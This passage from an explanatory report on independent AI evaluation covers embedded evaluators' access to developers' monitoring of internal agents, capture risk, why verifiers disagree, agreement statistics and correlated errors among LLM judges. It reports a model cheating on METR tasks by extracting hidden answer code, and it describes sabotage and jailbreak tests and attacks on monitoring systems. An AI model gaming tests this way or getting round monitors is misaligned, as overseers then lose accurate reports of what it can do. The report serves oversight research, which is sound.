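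OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on October 22. The summary described the system as it had been three months earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the exercise. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own. METR and Redwood said they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

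The same two organizations, working at the same company in overlapping weeks, got deeper access to the monitoring system than to the incident data but could tell the public less about the monitoring system. The difference has an innocent explanation, since describing live defenses helps an attacker more than describing a finished attack. But a developer could also offer deep access in exchange for silence, and readers would find it hard to tell which had happened.

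### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies could keep information out of the published text, but METR included a statement like the one in the Hugging Face report, saying that, except where noted, nothing they withheld was important to its conclusions.

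An appendix to this report contained the longer extracts from Rein's work at Anthropic. The report could not contain equivalent evidence about Google, Meta or OpenAI, because no other developer had hosted an embedded evaluator by then. The extracts therefore do not show that Anthropic's monitoring had more weaknesses than that of other developers.

This unevenness can make companies that are more open to evaluators look worse than those that are less open. A report on several companies should therefore state, beside each company's results, how many days evaluators spent inside it and which systems they examined. Readers could then tell when "no flaws found" describes a company that no evaluator had visited.

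### The promises of September 2026

Embedded assessment moved from pilots to public commitments in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to it as an ongoing arrangement, so that outsiders could verify whether developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues also record that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment.

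Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". These statements were hard to reconcile with the strict control that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought in early October, though by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on, according to Reuters. The difficulty is partly genuine, because information about how a developer trains or monitors a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of the model's risk. A promise to redact only secrets therefore does not settle what the public may read.

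The companies also fear that evaluators will carry know-how to competitors. According to Reuters, two measures under discussion were having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Observation protects secrets, but staff will speak less freely about their employer's failings in front of a colleague, so evaluators should at least be able to hold some interviews in private.

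The second measure looks easy to adopt, and Rein's two assignments would have complied with it because they were four months apart. A long waiting period between developers would have ruled him out for the OpenAI assignment and deprived the company of one of the few people who had attacked another company's monitoring from the inside.

The first evaluator Anthropic chose under its new commitment was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. When Anthropic announced the choice, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Accenture's existing ties to Anthropic will make that trust harder to earn. Kalkar and colleagues describe the arrangement as a partnership to create a full evaluation practice, which would give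 Accenture another commercial reason to keep Anthropic satisfied.

METR followed in October with a team at Anthropic, and OpenAI named four assessors in November. METR also continued to review Anthropic's written safety arguments, with reports on October 20 and November 5 about the company's August risk report. Embedded work and document review could support each other, because an embedded team can check whether safeguards work as the written argument describes.

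### Conditions for credible embedded work

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization GovAI, recommend that embedded evaluators cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and restrictions, and model alignment. The developer should give evaluators any other information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must explain to them. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to be present continuously, in addition to the quarterly public reports and editorial control described earlier. The developer should state publicly which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out, and later report publicly on its progress.

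The AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind the AEF-1 standard, has also endorsed embedded assessments, provided they meet minimum conditions for credibility. Evaluators set out the conditions in a public letter in September, which Reuters summarizes as independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

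None of the first three exercises would have met all these conditions.

| Recommended term | Anthropic's monitoring, March | Hugging Face incident, July to August | OpenAI's monitoring, July to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access equal to that of staff | Substantial, but to a subset of systems | Data on request; main model closed to staff too | Code, settings, documents and interviews, with an escort |
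| Continuous presence | Three weeks, one person | Six days, three people | Three weeks, two people |
| Detailed public report | Short notice, then extracts two months later | Yes, with redactions | Broad summary |
| Evaluators control the findings | Partly; METR vouched that no unmentioned redaction mattered | Partly; OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could say whether it mattered | Weakly; OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could not disclose it independently |

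Charnock and colleagues treat the early engagements as pilots, which is fair given their size. The engagements totaled roughly 60 working days on site at two companies, or about a quarter of one employee's year.

Continuous presence is the most expensive recommendation, and a simple calculation suggests how much it helps. Suppose a serious flaw appears in a monitoring system at a random time and stays open for eight weeks before the developer notices it. A single three-week visit each year would overlap with the flaw only if it appeared within a particular 11-week period, so the chance is 11/52, or about 21%. Four such visits at equal intervals would raise the chance to about 85%, and a permanent team would always be present while the flaw was open.

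A visit can overlap with a flaw and still miss it, and a team that arrives two days before the repair probably will. Quarterly visits would still provide most of the coverage of a permanent team, with 12 weeks of contact a year instead of 52, but only if the developer could not tidy up beforehand. That is a reason to let the evaluator choose some of the dates. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option, but regard periodic visits as a stopgap because a permanent team can also watch whether repairs last.

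### Evidence against capture

Kalkar and colleagues object to this trend. They argue that when companies set the terms, embedding evaluators reinforces a narrow, developer-centered purpose for independent evaluation and exposes the field to capture, in which evaluators gradually come to serve the companies they assess. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author and chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

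The early exercises partly support this objection. OpenAI excluded its own safeguards and response from the incident investigation. In both monitoring studies, the most complete output was a private report that helped the developer repair its defenses. This also benefits the public, but it is closer to providing the company with a security service than to informing outsiders about the company.

The choice of subject also leaves out most of the people AI systems affect. An evaluator inside the laboratory in the housing example could settle the question about deletion logs but would not learn whether the agent wrongly rejects applicants with poor English, because that depends on the contractor's software and the agency's applicants. Kalkar and colleagues are right that embedding at a few large developers cannot replace testing systems where people use them. Charnock and colleagues do not claim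 that it can, but evaluators are scarce, and anyone stationed at a developer is unavailable for other work. Money may be less of a constraint for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Capture is harder to observe than a narrow scope because a captured evaluator need not suppress anything. It might choose a milder adjective or accept a doubtful redaction to preserve its relationship with the developer. The admission by Wijk and colleagues shows that such pressure exists. However, METR published findings that embarrassed both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies let it return or continue. These cases do not show what a developer would do after a report that threatened a major release.

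The reply to Kalkar and colleagues is that outsiders without this access would miss the risks altogether. Rein thought that some of the flaws he found at Anthropic were easy to guess, but that many were far from obvious without technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack also began in a test inside OpenAI, so examining the finished product could not have prevented it. These are good reasons to want evaluators inside, but they do not establish that embedded teams find most of what matters, a distinction Brookings draws in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

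Nobody has yet compared an embedded team with a remote one on the same system, but two separate embedded teams could estimate how many flaws they had missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if it was equally good at finding the rest, its 10 are about half of the total. The total would then be about 20, and the teams, having found 16 between them, would have missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. A neutral party could compare the two lists without publishing the flaws.

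The risk of capture depends more on the developer's power over evaluators than on where they work. The developer would have much less leverage if an outside body chose the team, settled disputes over redactions and had to approve any early end to the assessment. Review by colleagues who work elsewhere would also help if they could read the whole draft, which most of METR's staff could not do after the Anthropic exercise. The cooling-off period for embedded evaluators could follow US banking law, which bars some senior examiners, for one year, from taking paid work at a bank they have supervised.

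A voluntary scheme has another weakness that better terms for evaluators would not fix. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order the disclosure of an embedded evaluator's notes. A developer that invites evaluators therefore creates evidence that others may use against it, which it could avoid by inviting nobody. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators notify the developer of any legal demand and ask the court for confidential treatment. That would reduce the risk of taking part, but the developers with the most to hide would still have the strongest reason to stay out.

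## Why verifiers reach different results

Two evaluators can be independent, competent and honest, and still publish different results for what looks like the same system. Before suspecting bias or averaging the results, a reader should check whether both evaluators measured the same thing. The reader can usually find out by answering six questions in order.

Suppose two evaluators, Harbor and Summit, test whether hidden instructions make the housing agent wrongfully approve applications. Harbor counts 4 successes in 1,000 attempts and Summit counts 21. The table shows what they might find when they compare their records.

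| Question | Finding | Summit's corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| Same system version? | The fingerprints match | 21 of 1,000 |
| Same claim? | Summit included 6 attempts in which the agent revealed data but approved nothing | 15 of 1,000 |
| Same access? | Both used the agent and read its logs | 15 of 1,000 |
| Same harness and elicitation? | Summit ran 100 attempts with the document filter off, and 5 of those succeeded | 10 of 900 |
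| Same scoring rule? | Summit counted 4 approvals that the agent canceled a moment later; Harbor ignored such cases | 6 of 900 |
| Same pass mark? | Both require 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% | 6 of 900 |

The remaining gap, 0.4% against about 0.7%, could easily be chance, but applying a pass mark can still produce different verdicts from compatible measurements. Harbor has enough evidence to return "met", while Summit has to return "could not be assessed" until it runs more attempts.

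The agent's faults remain even when the gap is explained, so the agency should still hear about the six disclosures, and it has to decide whether a canceled approval counts as harm. Harbor and Summit should also apply every correction to both sets of records, even if their numbers match halfway through the list. Otherwise they may miss an error that made Harbor's figure too low.

If the answer to all six questions is yes and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the remaining explanation is that the verifiers judged the evidence differently. For example, two caseworkers may read the same rejection letter and disagree about whether the applicant had proved hardship.

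### Different versions, claims and access

Checking which version of a system each verifier tested often resolves a disagreement. For example, OpenAI and Epoch AI had tested different versions of o3 when they reported very different FrontierMath scores.

Verifiers can also disagree because they are testing different claims, which is hard to notice when their tests have similar names. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) describes one test of whether a model keeps following its operator's instructions when a user pushes against them. In one conversation, the operator told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described what seemed to be a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. This counted as a failure on the test, although OpenAI thought the models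 had done the right thing. An evaluator checking whether a model obeys its operator and one checking whether it behaves safely would reach opposite verdicts on the same transcript.

Access affects which tests an evaluator can run. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exchange in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro, OpenAI's most capable reasoning model at the time, because it did not work with the interface their tools supported best.

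### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from ARC Prize, so different testers cannot explain the gap.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons.

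| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the two harnesses' scores is about 36 percentage points when both run at maximum effort. Reasoning effort hardly matters on the Provider Adapter harness, but it changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness. An evaluator that reports a Standard score without the effort setting therefore omits something almost as important as the harness.

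OpenAI had objected to the benchmark's usual harness in July because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With those two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its point that such settings matter a great deal.

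The right harness depends on the purpose of the evaluation. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with its maker's tools. A company choosing among models needs the Standard scores, but one that has already built its product on OpenAI's features would learn more from the adapter score.

It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol.

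Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union agree in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. How much evaluators should standardize prompts and settings depends on their aim, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do.

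### One set of attempts under three scoring rules

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) calculated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol under three different rules for handling attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
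|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

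All three estimates come from one evaluator and one set of attempts, so the disagreement is about what counts as completing a task. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with skill it did not show. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks, and the upper limit of the estimate rose to more than a year.

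The best way to count cheating depends on the claim being tested. A company that wants to give the model long programming jobs should count cheating as failure, because it needs the work done properly. Someone worried about hacking should look at the cheating separately, since finding holes in a test environment is a relevant skill. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of others partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

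Two evaluators using METR's usual rule could still report different time horizons. METR believes that a harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator that misses more of the cheating attempts would also report a longer horizon.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The 2025 exchange shows how an evaluator's tools can favor the models it knows best. Anthropic had built its harness for its own Claude models and required models to write tool requests as ordinary text, whereas OpenAI's models normally used a dedicated mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, often by writing that they would use a tool and then stopping.

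In a test of covert sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. The test used the proper mechanism but did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, and OpenAI criticized much the same limitation in ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference in success rates to how well each model could work with Anthropic's imperfect setup.

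Even two tests from the same company gave different results for o3. One of Anthropic's auditing agents, a program that questions another model and looks for bad behavior, held long conversations from 250 prepared starting points. In its results, o3 often behaved as well as the best Claude models or better. Another agent chose its own topics and held many short exchanges, and in its results o3 behaved no better than the Claude 4 models. The agents also ran on different versions of Claude, so the style of questioning may not be the only cause of the difference.

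OpenAI found a scoring problem in its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations, and an automated grader scored the answers. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, the researchers concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the gap.

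In one case, a landlord who despised disabled people and families with babies asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of the real reason. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria such as credit history and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. Correcting such grading errors helped Anthropic, a competitor, which makes OpenAI's account more believable than if the corrections had helped its own models.

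Results also depend on where the test questions came from. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had found the attacks by working on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then replayed them against other models. Claude did better than o3, but it may have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

Two evaluators could accept the same results and still rank the models differently if they disagree about whether refusals or false answers are worse. Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the factual questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. For medical advice, most people would prefer a refusal to a confident mistake, but the choice is less obvious for a tool that suggests leads to a researcher who will check each one.

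### Joint tests by government institutes

A "joint test" may involve only one measurement, so the number of institutes named on a report is a poor guide to how many times the same thing was measured. NIST described the American and British institutes' 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 as "separate but complementary", so neither set of results was a repeat of the other. Adan and colleagues describe the 2025 multilingual exercise, in which Singapore ran both models in all ten languages and partners such as Kenya judged the answers. Either arrangement can still produce useful work.

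*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later exercise with a better design for finding out why results differ. In its cybersecurity part, institutes from Britain, Australia and the European Union agreed on a common setup, then varied one setting at a time on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and InterCode.

The choice of puzzle set affected success far more than any setting did. Making the output more random reduced the success of one of the two models. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, partly because the models found ways around a missing tool. These workarounds took much more computation. On InterCode, removing the Python tool made one model process 13 times as much text and the other 120 times as much. An evaluator with a small computing budget could therefore record failures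 where one with a larger budget would record successes.

The exercise also measured how much results vary by chance. Two models each made ten attempts at every one of InterCode's 79 puzzles. One had both successes and failures on 57% of the puzzles, and the other on 49%. Even with identical tools, two evaluators that tried each puzzle once would produce quite different lists of the puzzles a model could solve. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then leveled off.

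The study closest to a true comparison of testers is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), by the Singaporean and Korean institutes. The institutes gave three agents 12 office and customer-service tasks that involved sensitive data. Both used the same agents, tasks, scoring criteria and automated judge, but each built its own testing software. The table covers the six tasks that Singapore designed and gives the share of runs in which the agent did every part of the task correctly.

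| Agent | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Agent B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Agent C | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Agent B came first in Singapore and last in Korea, but the institutes agreed that it handled sensitive data most safely. All 60 of Singapore's runs on these tasks and 59 of Korea's were free of safety mistakes.

Several parts of the software differed, so the totals cannot show which difference changed the ranking. A language model played the user in both places, but Singapore's took turns with the agent in conversation, while Korea's answered only when the agent called a special tool. The limits on run length and some of the simulated office systems also differed.

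Part of another gap comes from the scoring rule. On the six tasks that Korea designed, Agent C was fully correct in 65.4% of Singapore's counted runs and 50.0% of Korea's. Singapore left out eight runs that reached the length limit, and Korea had no such runs. If those eight count as failures, Singapore's figure falls to 56.7%, and the gap shrinks from about 15 points to about 7.

### Measuring agreement on cases

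When two verifiers judge the same cases, their rate of agreement can be misleading. If 95% of cases deserve a pass, a verifier that passes everything will agree with a perfect one 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose Harbor and Summit read the same 100 rejection letters from the housing agent and flag those they consider wrongful.

| | Summit passes | Summit flags | Total |
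|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Harbor flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 letters, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.85. If each had flagged letters at random, but at its actual rate, both would have passed a letter 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time and both would have flagged it 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.78. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

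κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here because both evaluators flagged only five of the 20 letters that at least one of them flagged. With just 100 letters, the estimate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.58.

Kappa assumes that both verifiers judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers, that the cases are independent of each other, and that each case fits exactly one category. Its basic version treats all disagreements as equally serious. Kappa also depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If Harbor and Summit had agreed on passing 45 letters and flagging 40, with the same 15 disagreements, kappa would be 0.70. Comparing kappas from tests with very different failure rates is therefore risky.

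Many AI evaluations report only raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. Seah and colleagues' headline measure, for example, is the share of tasks on which a human and an automated judge disagreed. The 94% agreement between caseworkers in the housing agent's record is also a raw figure, and a reader would need the full table of verdicts to know how much of it came from chance.

### Measuring agreement on scores

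Laboratories that measure the same quantity often compare their results with the normalized error, Eₙ. It divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

Eₙ = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their uncertainties, usually at 95% confidence. Suppose Harbor scores a system at 62 ± 4 and Summit scores it at 70 ± 5. The difference is 8 and the combined uncertainty is √(16 + 25), or about 6.4, so Eₙ is 1.25. Evaluators usually investigate values above 1. The two ranges, 58 to 66 and 65 to 75, overlap slightly even though Eₙ is above 1, so overlapping ranges don't prove that two results are consistent.

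The formula assumes that both evaluators measured the same quantity, that their errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and that they stated their uncertainties honestly. If Summit had reported the same score but claimed an uncertainty of plus or minus 9, Eₙ would have fallen to 0.81. An evaluator should therefore get no credit for a consistent result if its stated uncertainty is too wide to be useful.

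Eₙ assumes that the two results are independent, but they aren't when both evaluators use the same test questions, because the choice of questions affects both results. If each evaluator includes that variation in its uncertainty, the denominator is too large and Eₙ understates the disagreement. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are an extreme case because they come from the same attempts, so Eₙ would be meaningless for comparing them.

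The Singaporean and Korean results suit the measure better. If the 60 runs in each place are independent, Agent B's scores of 58.3% and 35.0% on Singapore's tasks each have an uncertainty of about 12 points. This gives an Eₙ of about 1.3, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. Eₙ is below 1 for the other two agents on these tasks and for all three agents on Korea's tasks. Agent B's reversal therefore deserves investigation more than the smaller gaps do, although the largest of six Eₙ values will sometimes exceed 1 by chance.

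### Finding a biased tester

Neither measure shows which of two verifiers is wrong. Measurement laboratories find out through proficiency testing. An organizer prepares identical samples, such as bottles of water with a known amount of lead, and sends them to many laboratories. Each laboratory measures its sample without consulting the others and reports a result with its uncertainty. The organizer compares the results with a reference value, which it knows from preparing the sample or gets from an especially accurate laboratory. If neither source is available, it may use the middle of the participants' results.

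A single bad result may be an accident, so the organizer repeats the exercise. A laboratory whose results are always slightly high has a bias, even if every result is within the limit. An unbiased laboratory has less than a 1% chance of erring on the same side eight times in a row. Sending two similar samples at once gives an earlier sign of bias. A laboratory with only random errors will often be high on one sample and low on the other, whereas a badly set instrument tends to push both results the same way.

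An AI version would need a fixed system that every evaluator can run, such as a published model with a known fingerprint. It would also need a reference value, which is harder to get. Nobody knows the true rate at which a real agent obeys hidden instructions, but an organizer could build a dummy agent that has a 3% chance of obeying them on each attempt. An evaluator that made 1,000 attempts should count between about 20 and 40 successes. One that reported 12 would probably have a faulty grader or incomplete logs. To test graders alone, the organizer could send out transcripts whose verdicts a panel of experts had already settled.

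Elicitation is harder to fit into this scheme. The best score anyone has obtained from a model is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If the organizer used the participants' average as the reference value, it would penalize the evaluator that was best at eliciting hidden abilities. The organizer could instead train a model to conceal a known ability and record which evaluators uncovered it.

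The organizer would have to be independent of both developers and participants. It should disguise some samples as ordinary work, since evaluators will take extra care when they know that someone is checking them. It would also need enough participants. Baek and colleagues could show that two institutes' results differed, but with only two institutes and no reference value, they could not tell from the scores alone which result was closer to the truth.

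### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between verifiers shows that a result is repeatable, but the verifiers may be repeating the same mistake. OpenAI's jailbreak test showed a false gap between Claude and o3, which OpenAI discovered because people read the answers. Anyone who had rerun the test with the same grader would probably have found the same gap, with a high kappa and an Eₙ close to zero.

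The Singaporean and Korean institutes' agreement that Agent B was the safest is similarly limited as evidence. They used the same criteria and the same automated judge, and the model behind the judge also played the user. If that model tends to overlook a certain kind of leak, both institutes would have missed it. Because the institutes built their software separately, some explanations for their agreement are less likely, such as a fault in one institute's simulated email system, but a shared error in the judging is still possible.

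Agreement between verifiers is stronger evidence about a system when they test it in different ways. If Harbor and Summit use the same attack documents and the same grader on the housing agent, Summit's matching result mostly confirms that Harbor ran the test correctly. It would be much stronger evidence about the agent if Summit wrote its own attacks and had caseworkers check the approvals against the agency's payment records.

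## Combining verdicts and settling disputes

An agency that commissions two evaluations of the same system needs a rule for combining them into one decision, and it should choose the rule before it sees the verdicts. Suppose the two evaluators, Harbor and Summit, each miss 10% of unsafe systems and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If the agency blocks a system when either evaluator flags it, an unsafe system gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, but the agency also blocks 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of safe systems. If it blocks a system only when both flag it, it misses 19% of unsafe systems but wrongly blocks 0.25% of safe ones.

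| Rule | Unsafe systems missed | Safe systems wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 5% |
| Two verifiers, block if either flags | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two verifiers, block only if both flag | 19% | 0.25% |
| Three verifiers, majority vote | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Five verifiers, majority vote | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The two rules for a pair of verifiers give different answers only when the verdicts split. If one in ten systems is unsafe, then out of 1,000 systems the evaluators will split on 18 unsafe ones and about 86 safe ones. When they split, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 17%. Blocking on a single flag makes sense if releasing an unsafe system does more than about 4.75 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. An agent that can pay out public money by itself probably meets that condition, while a tool whose suggestions a clerk checks probably doesn't. Requiring two flags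 also suits penalties that are hard to undo, such as canceling a contract.

A third verifier improves both figures. Its vote can affect the majority verdict only when the first two verifiers disagree, which would happen for about one system in ten here. The agency can therefore hire a third verifier only for those cases and get the same results as using three throughout.

Voting has drawbacks even with independent verifiers. It makes things worse if most of them are wrong more often than right on the question. It also leaves out the reasons for each verdict. If Summit produces a document that makes the housing agent approve a false claim every time, and anyone can repeat the attack, it doesn't matter that two other evaluators found nothing.

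Voting on verdicts also discards the measurements behind them. Harbor found 4 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts and Summit found 6 in 900, and they reached different verdicts. Together the counts make 10 in 1,900, which is enough to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.9% and so within the 1% limit. Adding the counts is valid only if the attempts were comparable and independent and both evaluators applied the same corrections.

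### What shared errors do

The figures so far assume independent errors. If each of two evaluators misses a share e of unsafe systems, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

e² + r × e(1 − e)

The first term is the miss rate if the evaluators' errors are independent, and the second is what shared errors add. With e = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, instead of 1%. At r = 1 it misses 10%, the same as one evaluator alone.

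Hiring more verifiers does not fix this if they all share a blind spot. In a simple model, the verifiers make one common judgment on half of the cases and judge the other half independently, which gives every pair a correlation of 0.5. Three verifiers voting by majority then miss 6.4% of unsafe systems, five miss 5.4%, and no panel of any size gets below 5%.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes.

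In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

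Six of the programs never failed, and every program succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in understanding. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Having programmers with different backgrounds did little to prevent shared mistakes. The common faults all involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer had made several of them.

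The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had not tested independence in their own studies, and that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities had since confirmed the result.

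Voting made failures much less common. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while three programs voting together failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, their measured failure rates imply that the three would have failed on about one input per million, so assuming independence would have overstated the system's reliability by a factor of about 40.

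The question matters again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people using these models to generate many programs from one specification. Evaluators do much the same when they use several models to judge the same answer.

### Panels of language models

Language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

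An error that two models share is especially harmful when one grades the other, because the grader marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, graders consistently overrated models weaker than themselves.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a correlated group is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, it is

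n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. They first used five small open models, each judging under two sets of instructions, and then three leading commercial models.

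| Study | Judges | Items | Average error correlation | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 1,000 | 0.39 | 2.2 independent judges |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models, two sets of instructions each | 1,133 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 400 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last row is the most worrying for evaluators. Its three models come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

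Unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 items, and about 9% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges' errors were independent. An evaluator that sends only split cases to human reviewers would miss these errors, so the reviewers also need a random sample of the unanimous cases.

Kohli counts an answer as wrong if it differs from that of most of the 100 people, which is debatable for an ambiguous sentence. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges. Choosing one model per family did not help either. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best one alone scored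 90.5%. However, an evaluator can identify the best model only if the evaluator already has some correct answers to compare against.

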